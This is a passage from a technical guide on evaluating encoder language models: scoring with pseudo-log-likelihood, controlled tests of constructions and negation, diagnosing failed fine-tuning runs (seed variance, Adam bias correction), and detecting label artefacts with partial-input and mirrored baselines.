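Looking up the wrong token can also ruin a score. DeBERTa-base's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats a preceding space as part of the word. According to the documentation for He and colleagues' model, "Hello" is token 31,414 at the start of a text and token 20,920 after a space. A tester who looks up "richer" without its space will compare the probabilities of tokens that hardly ever occur mid-sentence. Weissweiler and colleagues took their adjectives from RoBERTa's vocabulary, and an encoder with a different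 vocabulary may split some of them into pieces.

After these checks, the deciding step is to repeat the comparative correlative test with the corrected weights. If pairs with both answers right then clearly outnumber pairs with both wrong, the 2022 score was caused by the software. If DeBERTa keeps choosing the same word regardless of the rules, the preference comes from the trained model, and what the encoder has learned remains an open question.

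### Scoring answers of more than one token

The prediction at a single blank is enough to score the candidates only if each candidate is a single token. One of Abramson and Emami's items is about why people are supposed to take salt tablets "when ___ sweat a lot", and the candidates are "people" and "salt tablets". "Salt tablets" is more than one token, so it does not fit in a single blank.

The usual solution is the pseudo-log-likelihood, or PLL. The tester inserts a candidate, hides one token of the sentence at a time, notes the probability that the head gives to the hidden token, and adds up the logarithms:

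PLL(*W*) = Σᵢ log *P*(*wᵢ* | all other tokens of *W*)

The prediction is the candidate whose sentence has the higher sum of token log probabilities. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 contribute −0.7 and −1.6. The method needs no training, but the model has to process the sentence once for every token in it.

Encoders can score well with it. Abramson and Emami used it to test encoders that had not been fine-tuned on such puzzles, on the original Winograd schemas and on more than 40,000 similar puzzles from the WinoGrande dataset. BERT-large scored 66 percent on the Winograd schemas and 57 percent on WinoGrande, RoBERTa-large 77 and 71, and ALBERT, an encoder whose layers share their weights, 81 and 77. ALBERT was also the slowest, taking more than 17 hours on a machine with four graphics processors, compared with four hours for RoBERTa-large.

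A PLL is not the logarithm of a real probability, though. A decoder computes the probability of a text by predicting each token from the ones before it, whereas a PLL is computed by predicting each token from those on both sides, including the rest of the same word. This inflates the scores of words that the tokenizer splits. DeBERTa's tokenizer cuts "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" into nine pieces, and each is almost certain once the other eight are visible. Samuel found that the largest DeBERTa gave this word a higher PLL (−2.1) than "super" (−9.6), although people use "super" far more often. Samuel puts the gap at seven orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 1,800 if the logarithms are natural.

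In a two-choice test, a candidate can thus win just because it is split into several tokens. Some testers divide the PLL by the number of tokens, because longer sentences otherwise tend to get lower sums. This gives split words an even larger advantage. For example, −2.1 divided by nine is −0.23, while "super" stays at −9.6.

Samuel's remedy is to hide the next two tokens along with the one being scored, so that the end of a word no longer gives away its beginning. Names have the same problem, since "Siegrist" gives away "Stephan". Samuel therefore compared scoring rules on ReCoRD, where the candidates are names from a news article:

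| Scoring rule | Accuracy of DeBERTa 1.5B on ReCoRD |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PLL, one token hidden | 80.9 |
| Two tokens hidden | 86.0 |
| Three tokens hidden | 87.1 |
| Four tokens hidden | 86.9 |
| All tokens of the word hidden | 75.8 |
| Left to right, as in a decoder | 77.2 |

The model and the questions are the same in every row, but the score varies by 11 points. Hiding the whole word gave the lowest score, although Kauf and Ivanova proposed it in 2023 to solve this problem. DeBERTa's pretraining hid runs of up to three tokens, so the best rule may well be different for another encoder.

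### Better items for rare constructions

Even a good head and a sensible scoring rule cannot rescue items that ask for something other than what the tester wants to know. Scivetti and colleagues redesigned a test of meaning for four expressions that resemble each other: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". Take this sentence:

> I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one.

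"Let alone" implies a scale on which the huge rock is harder to lift than the tiny one. A reader who understands this should expect "Lifting a tiny rock is *easier* than lifting a huge one" rather than "*harder*". But general knowledge about rocks gives the same answer, so a model with that knowledge would predict "*easier*" even if it did not process "let alone".

The researchers therefore compared each sentence with a control in which "or" replaces the expression: "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one." For each version they computed how strongly the model prefers the plausible continuation:

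Δ = log *P*(plausible continuation) − log *P*(implausible continuation)

An item counts as correct if the preference is stronger with the expression than with "or". Over *k* items, the accuracy is:

Accuracy = (1/*k*) Σ 1[Δ(let alone) > Δ(or)]

The bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and as 0 otherwise. Suppose an encoder assigns "easier" a probability of 0.3 and "harder" 0.1 after "let alone", and 0.2 and 0.1 after "or". The two values of Δ are 1.10 and 0.69, so the item is scored as correct. If "easier" had a probability of 0.4 after "or", the second Δ would be 1.39 and the item would be scored as wrong, even though the sensible answer was more probable both times. The rule therefore gives no credit for world knowledge alone, and a constant preference for one word cancels out. The researchers also varied the order of the two objects and balanced how often each word was right.

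They tested 12 encoders and 24 decoders. For the encoders they read the probability of the decisive word directly and then repeated the test with a PLL that allows for split words:

| Encoder | Accuracy, decisive word | Accuracy, PLL |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 49.5 | 42.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 66.9 | 65.8 |
| ModernBERT-large | 84.8 | 86.4 |
| Ettin 150M | 78.0 | 76.1 |
| Ettin 400M | 93.3 | 92.5 |
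| Ettin 1B | 71.9 | 76.6 |

The ranking hardly depends on the scoring rule, and it follows model size only loosely. The Ettin encoder with a billion parameters does worse than the one with 400 million, mostly because its results are uneven, with 94 percent on "much less" but 57 percent on "not to mention". Across all 36 models, larger ones still tended to score higher, and the best was a decoder, Pythia with 12 billion parameters, at 96.5 percent.

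These figures are less precise than the number of sentence pairs suggests. Each expression has about 3,500 pairs, but they come from 198 templates on only four scales, such as small to large or ugly to beautiful, and one scale supplies more than half of the templates. ModernBERT-base scored 34 percent and the smallest Ettin model scored 32 percent, both far below chance. With so few scales, a consistent bias that happens to give wrong answers on one or two of them could produce such scores.

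A harder version makes the expression contradict world knowledge, as in "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one." The sentence implies that the huge rock is easier to lift, and a model that has learned what "let alone" means should lean towards that conclusion. Pythia 12B did so quite reliably. The 400-million-parameter Ettin encoder was weaker on these items, and was not consistently above chance for much of the training period the researchers examined. Its 93 percent may therefore depend partly on sentences in which the expression agrees with world knowledge.

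### What the new test revises

In 2025, some of the same researchers published a negative result on "let alone". Their items included "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate." Nothing about the colours suggests a scale, so a model could fail even if it had learned how "let alone" normally works. They also tested only one small decoder, with 125 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, about as much language as a child might hear. The 2026 results show that an encoder with 400 million parameters can grasp the meaning of rare constructions, at least in natural contexts. This revises the broader impression, from the 2025 study and similar ones, that only the very largest models can. The negative finding still holds for models trained on as little language as a child hears, since all of them failed the new test too.

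The 2022 result on the comparative correlative is not directly comparable, because Scivetti and colleagues did not test that construction and DeBERTa was not among their 36 models. Their measure is also more lenient. A model passes an item if "let alone" shifts its scores toward the right continuation, even if the wrong one still scores higher. In the 2022 test, the right word had to score higher than the wrong one, and the model had to apply a made-up rule, such as one connecting cold with wealth, to two people it had never encountered.

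The two tests have four encoders in common, the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and the results for these partly agree. Both BERT models scored at chance on the new test and showed no sign of having learned the rules on the old one. RoBERTa-base scored 60 to 63 percent on the old test with adjective calibration but only 53 percent on the new one. RoBERTa-large scored above chance on the new test and, after calibration, on the old one. Its success on the new test makes it less likely that its calibrated scores in 2022 were a fluke, though success on one construction is only weak evidence about another.

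The comparison with a control could also be used on the comparative correlative. The tester would measure whether swapping "richer" and "poorer" in the rules moves the encoder's preference towards the newly correct word, even if the same word still wins. For example, an encoder might favour "richer" in both items of a pair but favour it less when "poorer" is correct. Counting decision flips misses such a shift, and 82 percent of the largest DeBERTa's pairs could contain one. With a random head, about half the shifts should go in the right direction.

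### Negation and the wrong kind of success

Faulty items can also give a misleading picture of a model. In early tests of negation, a model had to complete factual sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". BERT tended to predict "bird" both times, and researchers concluded that it ignored "not". But these items test memory for facts as well as negation, and almost any noun can complete the negative sentence, so it has no single correct answer.

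Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) avoided this with short texts that contain all the necessary information. In one, an architect named Jessica "doesn't like to sail". The text then goes on to something she does like to do, so "sail" cannot be the answer. In the positive version, she tries to sail as often as possible, and "sail" is a natural answer. Models repeated the verb less often after the negative sentence, which suggested that they took account of the negation.

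Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2023), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, repeated a reduced version of the experiment and found two flaws. First, the positive and negative texts differed in more than the negation, and small changes in wording had large effects. Adding "really" before "like" raised the rate at which BERT-large repeated the forbidden verb from 3 to 74 percent. Second, a model could pass without using the negation. In one pattern, RoBERTa-large repeated the verb in only 32 percent of the positive texts. In the rest it already predicted another verb, so avoiding the forbidden verb after a negation did not show that the negation had any effect.

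Their own test starts from sentences like this:

> Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___.

The test includes only combinations of name, profession and verb for which the model predicts the same verb again, here "smoke". Every model therefore starts at 100 percent repetition, and the test measures how often a small edit changes the prediction. If Jessica *doesn't* like to smoke, or *isn't* happy to, "smoke" becomes a wrong prediction. It fits again with both negations, and it still fits when "happy" becomes "very happy".

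| Edit | Should the verb disappear? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doesn't like" | Yes | 1.2% | 16.5% | 82.8% |
| "isn't happy" | Yes | 3.6% | 44.7% | 64.7% |
| Both negations | No | 1.5% | 9.7% | 43.5% |
| "very happy" | No | 25.5% | 42.9% | 26.0% |

BERT-large changes its predictions in nearly half of the cases with "isn't happy", but it does so almost as often with "very" (last row), so it may simply be reacting to an extra word. BERT-base reacts more to "very" than to either negation. Only RoBERTa-large roughly follows the expected pattern, and it still predicts the forbidden verb in 17 percent of the texts with "doesn't like" and 35 percent of those with "isn't happy". It also changes its answer in 43.5 percent of the texts with two negations, where no change is needed. The test covers only combinations that pass the initial filter, which for RoBERTa-large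 was about 18 percent of those tried.

As a further control, Kletz and colleagues wrote texts whose second sentence either repeated the first name or used a different one. If Judith doesn't like to drink, we learn nothing about whether Janet does. Negating the first sentence made RoBERTa-large drop the verb in 64 percent of the texts when the name stayed the same, but in only 2 to 11 percent when it changed. BERT-large dropped it in about 6 percent of the texts in both cases.

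## Checking whether the fine-tuning run failed

Fine-tuning removes the prediction head along with its faults, but the training run can fail, so a single run that ends at chance is weak evidence about the encoder. BERT-large might reach 70 percent on a small dataset with one seed and 50 percent with another, even with the same pretrained weights, examples and settings. The seed determines only the starting weights of the classifier head, the order of the training examples and some smaller random choices.

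Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, tested how much the seed matters by fine-tuning BERT-large 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks. On the three smaller tasks, they combined 25 sets of starting weights for the head with 25 data orders, for 625 runs per task. The head has only 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights, but its starting values mattered about as much as the order of the examples. On RTE, which has about 2,500 training pairs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across all runs. It was still 6.6 points among runs with the same starting weights and 6.7 among runs with the same data order, so fixing just one of them does not make the results reliable. On the largest task, which has 67,000 training examples from film reviews, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

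The choice of random seed can also make a model look better than it usually is. The best run on RTE scored 77.3 percent, about seven points above earlier published results for the same model.

### Signs of a failed run

In two-label classification, the clearest sign of a failed run is a training loss that starts near 0.693 and stays there. A classifier that gives each label a probability of 0.5 has this loss (−ln 0.5) on every item, so a loss that stays near it means the classifier has learned nothing, even about examples it has processed several times. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) plots ten failed runs on RTE, and the loss stayed close to its starting value in all of them.

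The loss to look for in a failed run depends on the label frequencies. A classifier that ignores its input does best by giving each label a probability equal to its frequency *p*, which results in a loss of −Σ *p* ln *p*. For two labels split 75 to 25, this loss is 0.56.

Another sign is that the classifier gives almost every item the same label. On a balanced test, this produces a score of fifty percent and a pair accuracy of zero. The classifier may still be confident in its predictions. In *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (2026), a DeBERTa-v3 model fine-tuned on a very small, unbalanced dataset gave every test item the most frequent label with high confidence. Adding retrieved evidence to the input did not change the number of right or wrong predictions.

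The third sign, visible only when comparing runs with different seeds, is that the scores fall into two clusters with little in between. On RTE and on MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, Dodge and colleagues found one cluster near the score for always giving the most frequent label and another well above it. The two groups often separated early. On CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, the failing runs were distinguishable halfway through the first pass over the data.

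Some failed runs don't give every item the same label. In *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, Bui and Wang (2026) distinguish a collapsed model, which does, from one that gives varied labels but hasn't learned a useful way to tell the items apart.

A mediocre score on new examples does not by itself show that a fine-tuning run failed, because a model can fit its training data and still generalize only partly. In *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the word-sense task WiC labelled all its training examples correctly, with a training loss of 0.0006, but scored only 70 percent on new ones.

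### Vanishing gradients

Mosbach and colleagues investigated the cause with 25 seeds for each setting. They first used the recipe that BERT's developers had recommended, which makes three passes over the data with a learning rate (which scales the size of each weight change) of 0.00002. The learning rate rises from zero during the first tenth of the steps, called the warm-up, and then falls back to zero. With this recipe, BERT-large averaged 50.9 percent on RTE, below the 53 percent it would score by always giving the most frequent label. The best run reached 67.5 percent, so the model could learn the task, but most runs evidently failed. BERT-base did not have this problem.

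The gradient shows how each weight should change to lower the loss. Training computes it from the top layer downwards, multiplying at each layer by factors that depend on the weights there. If these factors are small, hardly any gradient reaches the lower layers. Mosbach's team found this when they compared a failed run on RTE with a successful one. In the failed run, only the top layers received sizeable gradients. In the successful run, the gradients were also small at first but grew after about 70 steps, and by the end they were almost a hundred times larger than in the failed run. RoBERTa and ALBERT showed the same pattern.

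Bui and Wang's measurements help explain why a model gets stuck in this state. After a failed run of RoBERTa-large on COPA, a task about causes and effects, they compared the opening token's vectors for ten training examples and found them nearly identical, whatever the label. A classifier head that always receives the same vector can only give the same answer. Examples with different labels then push the weights in opposite directions, so the changes largely cancel out. In 90 percent of the steps of a failed run, the gradients from correctly and incorrectly classified examples pointed in broadly opposite directions.

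Mosbach and colleagues' comparison of two runs does not prove that small gradients cause the failure, since the failure could also cause the small gradients. But their maps of the loss support the idea that the failed model is stuck, because they show it in a flat valley with a poor loss, separated from the successful model by a ridge of higher loss.

#### Why forgetting is a poor explanation

Some researchers had blamed failed runs on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new task. Mosbach's team tested three failed and three successful models on filling in missing words in Wikipedia text. The failed models had become much worse at it, and the successful ones slightly worse. The team then restored the pretrained weights one layer at a time, starting from the top. Doing this for about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the ability,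 so the lower layers had stayed largely intact.

The failed models had learned nothing new that could have displaced the old knowledge, since their training loss was still near 0.693. Forgetting therefore looks like a side effect of continued changes to the top layers, which still receive gradients even though the changes do not help with the task. A failed run is no evidence that fine-tuning erased what the encoder knew about a construction, and even less that the encoder never knew it.

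#### Why small datasets are a poor explanation

Failures are more common on small datasets, but a small dataset normally also means fewer training steps. To separate the two, Mosbach and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from each of three larger datasets. When they trained for three passes over these examples, many more runs failed than on the full data. They then trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken. On two of the tasks none of the 25 runs failed, and on the third only one did.

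They repeated this on SciTail, an inference dataset built from science questions:

| Training on SciTail | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 23,596 examples, 3 passes | 95.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 examples, 3 passes | 69.8 | 17.9 |
| 1,000 examples, 71 passes | 87.5 | 0.9 |

Even after long training, the model scores almost eight points lower when it has fewer examples. But training longer removes the large spread in the second row, even with no new examples.

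### Adam's missing bias correction

Part of the problem was a change to Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average *m* of the gradient *g* and a running average *v* of its square:

*m*ₜ = β₁*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)*g*ₜ

*v*ₜ = β₂*v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)*g*ₜ²

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects them before changing the weight θ:

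θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · [*m*ₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)] / (√[*v*ₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)] + ε)

Here α is the learning rate, *t* is the number of the step and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. BERT's developers left out the two divisions by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, and several popular software libraries copied the omission. Without them, each step is too large by a factor of

(1 − β₁ᵗ) / √(1 − β₂ᵗ)

With the usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the factor for the first step is 0.1 / √0.001, or about 3.2. It rises to 6.6 around step 12, because *m* approaches its long-run value faster than *v* does. It then falls to 3.2 by step 100 and is still 1.3 at step 1,000.

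Warm-up makes the first few steps tiny, but it ends too soon to solve the problem. Three passes over RTE with 16 examples per step take 468 steps, so the warm-up ends at about step 47. The factor is still 4.6 at that point, so the nominal learning rate of 0.00002 acts like 0.00009. A run on MNLI takes tens of thousands of steps, and for most of them the factor is practically 1. This fits with fine-tuning on MNLI already being fairly stable.

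In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large with and without Adam's bias correction, using 50 seeds on each of four small GLUE datasets. Without the correction, 48 percent of the RTE runs scored below 55 percent. The correction made results vary much less on all four datasets. In another experiment, with the correction and 20 seeds, RTE accuracy averaged 69.5 percent after three passes through the training data and 72.3 percent after longer training. On 1,000 examples from MNLI, longer training raised the average from 52.2 to 67.5 percent.

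Longer training can eventually make up for the missing correction, according to both teams. Mosbach and colleagues recommended using both, with 20 passes over a small dataset. The table compares this with the old recipe (means and standard deviations over 25 seeds):

| Task | Old recipe | With correction and 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 67.3 ± 2.7 |
| MRPC (F1) | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 90.3 ± 0.8 |
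| CoLA (correlation × 100) | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

Adam's bias correction made less difference for RoBERTa, perhaps because of its different settings. With β₂ = 0.98, the first uncorrected step is about 0.7 times the corrected size, and later steps are at most 1.6 times the corrected size. If RoBERTa still fails, the cause is probably something else.

### Do newer runs still fail?

The missing correction is mostly a matter of history, and at least one library had restored it by default in July 2019. But failed runs have not disappeared. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 tasks, and Bui and Wang used ten seeds on six tasks. Some of their results:

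| Study | Task | Training examples | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | COPA | 400 | 73.2 | 12.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | RTE, SuperGLUE version | 2,500 | 69.6 | 18.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | RTE, GLUE version | 2,490 | 84.0 | 0.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | QQP (matching questions) | 363,846 | 92.0 | 0.1 |
| Bui and Wang | COPA | 400 | 74.7 | 15.7 |
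| Bui and Wang | RTE | 2,490 | 76.2 | 15.4 |
| Bui and Wang | MultiRC (questions on a paragraph) | 27,243 | 74.1 | 14.5 |

Probably none of Zhou and colleagues' five runs on the SuperGLUE version of RTE scored near their mean of 69.6 percent. Two runs at about 50 percent and three at about 83 percent would give that mean and nearly the same spread as they reported. Results barely varied on the GLUE version, which is the same task with about as many examples. The reason may be that the GLUE runs used half the learning rate, 0.00001, but this was not a controlled comparison.

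Bui and Wang state that they followed the advice of the two 2020 papers, but they did so only in part. They trained for 3 to 10 passes instead of 20, and their list of settings does not mention warm-up. Their failed runs are therefore weaker evidence that the advice is not enough. On COPA, ten passes come to at most 400 steps, so Mosbach's team would have expected failures. The many failures on MultiRC are harder to explain by short training, because those runs took at least 8,000 steps.

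Their remedy gives correctly classified examples almost no weight at the start of training and full weight by the end. This raised RoBERTa-large's average over the six tasks from 78.7 to 85.8 percent and lowered the average standard deviation from 11.1 to 1.4 points. They did not try it on DeBERTa or ModernBERT. Training only a small number of added parameters, another common suggestion, reduced the variation but did not prevent failures.

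The evidence on other encoders is mixed. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), DeBERTa-v3-large gave stable results across five seeds on full datasets. But when Weller and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v2 to compare it with Ettin on retrieval, training diverged at every learning rate they tried until they lowered the rate to 0.00001 and extended the warm-up from 5 to 20 percent of the steps.

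*ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025) compares French encoders of three designs, pretrained on the same text. In several cases, only the ModernBERT versions failed to learn a question-answering task, and they were particularly sensitive to the learning rate. With well-chosen settings, their scores on that task varied by less than half a point across five seeds. In *Why Advanced Encoders Lag on Sparse Retrieval?* (2026), a ModernBERT retrieval model's scores varied even less, with a standard deviation of 0.04 points across five seeds on a large retrieval benchmark.

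The published GLUE scores for Ettin do not show how often runs fail, because Weller and colleagues tried 160 combinations of settings per task and reported the best. For RTE and two other small tasks, they also started from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI, a step that Zhang and colleagues found to improve results on small datasets.

### How to check a run

A tester who suspects a failed run should:

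1. Plot the training loss and count how often the classifier gives each label. If possible, also record the size of the gradients in the lower layers.
2. Make sure that Adam's bias correction is on.
3. Use a warm-up of at least 10 percent of the steps and a learning rate of 0.00002 or lower.
4. Train for longer, for example 20 passes over a few thousand examples, until the training loss is close to zero. In Mosbach's experiments, accuracy on new examples did not fall even when the loss reached 0.00001.
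5. Repeat the run with at least ten and preferably twenty seeds, varying both the starting weights of the head and the data order.
6. Report every run, including the failed ones.

With only a few seeds, you can easily miss that some runs fail. If a fifth of all runs fail, five seeds will all succeed 33 percent of the time, ten seeds 11 percent and twenty seeds only 1 percent. Even if five runs on a dataset all succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 45 percent. Zhang and colleagues recommend only five or ten runs, but they wanted to find one good model, which takes fewer runs than estimating a failure rate.

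Zhou and colleagues cite a survey by Bethard in which 24 of 85 papers used a single fixed seed. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) also found two clusters of results when fine-tuning a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 700 examples. The paper reports every run but acknowledges that three to six seeds per setting were too few to estimate how often training collapses.

Suppose a tester fine-tunes an encoder with 20 seeds on a task with two equally frequent labels. Ten runs end at 50 percent accuracy and ten at 86. The mean is 68 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 76, and no run scored in that range. Half the runs learned the task well and half learned nothing, but a reader who saw only the mean, or the median, which is also 68 percent, could conclude that the model had partly learned the task. The tester should report that ten of the twenty runs failed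 and that the others averaged 86 percent.

Comparing means can also be misleading. If a second training method produces the same two scores but fails in only two runs, its mean is 82.4 percent. The method would seem to improve the model by 14 points, although its successful runs score no higher than before.

Ordinary variation between seeds is much smaller than the gap between the two clusters. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), four runs on the full data scored between 86.8 and 86.9 percent. With a fifth of the data, the standard deviation was 1.6 points, though from only two seeds.

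A tester who wants to know what the encoder can learn can reasonably leave out failed runs, but should report how many there were. The rule for excluding a run should be fixed in advance and based on the training loss. Dropping runs for scoring low on the balanced test will raise the average even if all the differences are due to luck. Dodge and colleagues suggest starting many runs and stopping the least promising after 20 to 30 percent of training, which saves computing time, but the tester should still report the stopped runs.

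### Scores that a failed run cannot explain

DeBERTa was not fine-tuned for the comparative correlative test, so a failed fine-tuning run cannot explain its score there. A failed run also cannot explain why a classifier does well on its own benchmark but scores near chance on a balanced test, because doing well on the benchmark shows that it learned something from its training examples.

A good MNLI score rules out a failed run only if it comes from the same trained weights as the balanced-test score. A tester might quote the published MNLI score but run the balanced test on a newly fine-tuned copy of the encoder. The new run could have failed even though the published one succeeded, so the tester should first measure the copy's own MNLI score. If the balanced test has its own training examples and needs a new classifier head, the additional fine-tuning can fail even if the model did well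 on MNLI. Successful runs with similar MNLI scores can also score differently on a balanced test because they learned different things.

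## Checking the benchmark for label artefacts

A classifier can do well on a benchmark without doing the benchmark's task. If the item writers used "not" more often in right answers than in wrong ones, fine-tuning rewards the classifier for choosing answers that contain "not". Balancing the items removes this label artefact, and the score may then fall to fifty percent. If this happens, the classifier hasn't lost any ability, because its earlier score depended on the artefact.

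### An argument task that BERT seemed to solve

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned BERT-large on a task about everyday arguments. Each item contains a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly", and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is "Other search engines do not redirect to Google". The wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google", which would leave people no choice and so support the opposite claim. The dataset's designers wanted every wrong warrant, combined with the reason, to imply that the claim is false.

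Untrained people chose the right warrant 79.8 percent of the time and trained people 90.9 percent. In an earlier competition on the task, only one system scored above 60 percent. BERT's best run reached 77.0 percent. With only 1,210 training items, five of its 20 runs failed, so the median of 71.2 percent describes a typical run better than the mean of 67.1 percent. Niven and Kao found BERT's accuracy suspiciously high, because answering the Google item requires knowledge of search engines and monopolies that the item does not supply.

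### Productivity and coverage

To find out what BERT was using, they measured how much single words give away. For a cue *k*, such as the word "not", they define:

- **applicability** *α*ₖ: the number of items in which *k* occurs in one warrant but not in the other
- **productivity** *π*ₖ: the share of those items in which the warrant with *k* is the right one
- **coverage** *ξ*ₖ = *α*ₖ / *n*: the share of all *n* items to which the cue applies

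Suppose a benchmark has ten items, and "not" occurs in them as follows:

| Items | "Not" in the right warrant | "Not" in the wrong warrant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Yes | No |
| 6 | No | Yes |
| 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 to 10 | No | No |

The cue applies to items 1 to 6, so its coverage is 6/10 = 0.6. It points to the right warrant in five of those six, so its productivity is 5/6 = 0.83. A classifier that follows the cue where it applies and guesses elsewhere has an expected accuracy of

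*ξπ* + (1 − *ξ*)/2 = 0.5 + 0.2 = 70 percent.

In the real dataset, "not" has a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64, so following it would give 57 percent accuracy. In the test set, its productivity is 0.52 and following it would give about 52 percent, so "not" cannot explain BERT's score by itself. Niven and Kao found weaker signals in "is", "do" and "are", and strong ones in "cannot" and "will not". BERT relied less on "not" than two simpler models did on the items it found easy, so it had apparently learned to combine cues.

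### Leaving out part of the input

A partial-input baseline can pick up many such cues at once, including ones that nobody has thought of. Niven and Kao trained BERT again with the claim, the reason or both missing:

| What BERT saw | Best run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0 | 71.2 |
| Warrants only | 71.2 | 67.5 |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0 | 57.4 |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2 | 50.3 |

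BERT still reached 71 percent when it was given neither the claim nor the reason, which leaves no argument to complete. Niven and Kao add the 3.8 points that the reason contributes to the best run and the 2.0 points that the claim contributes, arrive at about 77, and conclude that cues account for the entire score. This sum is weak evidence because best runs depend on luck, the gains from the reason and the claim need not add up when both are given, and the median scores fall when BERT is given more of the argument.

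The median of 50.3 in the last row probably reflects failed runs, since the best run with the same input reached 73.2. Someone who trained this baseline only once could easily have concluded that the claims and warrants contain no artefacts.

### Cancelling the cue

The better evidence comes from a mirrored dataset. Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated. Because the wrong warrant supports the opposite claim, it becomes the right one in the copy:

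| | Original item | Mirrored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Right warrant | Others do not redirect to Google | All others redirect to Google |
| Warrant chosen by looking for "not" | Others do not redirect (right) | Others do not redirect (wrong) |

Mirroring the ten-item example produces 20 items. The cue now applies to 12 of them and picks the right warrant in six (five originals and one copy). Its coverage is still 0.6, but its productivity is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Any rule based only on the warrants also does no better than guessing, because it picks the same warrant in an item and its mirrored copy and is right in only one of them.

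Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items and tested it on the mirrored set. The best run scored 53.3 percent and the median was 50.5 percent. They conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension", which fairly describes these fine-tuned classifiers. The result is weaker evidence about the pretrained encoder, because the cues helped predict the training labels, so fine-tuning did little to make BERT use anything else it might have known.

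Abramson and Emami report scores without fine-tuning for two versions of the task, the second presumably the mirrored one. RoBERTa-large scored 60.6 percent on the first and 59.9 percent on the second. If that reading is right, removing the artefact barely lowered the score of an encoder that had never trained on it. ALBERT's results are less encouraging, at 49.3 and 55.4 percent.

Mirroring cancels cues in the warrants, but cues that link claims with warrants can remain. In the original Google item, both the claim and the right warrant contain "not". In the mirrored copy, neither does. A classifier can therefore get both items right, without understanding either, by choosing the warrant with "not" only when the claim contains it. Niven and Kao report that training on mirrored items raised BERT above chance, and they attribute this to such cues. They prevented it by training only on the originals.

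### Inference without the premise

In natural language inference, the usual partial-input baseline sees only the hypothesis. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier that treats a text as a collection of words and word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network that also takes account of word order. Both teams tested MNLI and its predecessor SNLI, whose premises are photo captions:

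| Dataset | Most frequent label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, familiar kinds of text | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

The crowdworkers' habits explain much of this. They often used "nobody", "no" or "never" to contradict a caption. They added a reason or an adjective to write a neutral hypothesis, one that might be true, and this made it longer. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. Some habits may come from the instructions, which illustrated entailment by describing two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in the dataset.

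Poliak and colleagues tested a baseline that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and it beat the most frequent label on six. It scored 86.6 percent on a dataset about the roles of people and things in a sentence, above the best published result (80.6 percent) for a model that also saw the premise. It scored 50 percent on a dataset about pronouns. How a dataset was made did not reliably predict how well the baseline did.

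Cues in the hypothesis alone can bring a model to about 55 percent on MNLI. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa scores 91.7 percent, so it must be using the premise for much of the difference. However, it could be using the premise crudely, for example by counting shared words, and a hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect that.

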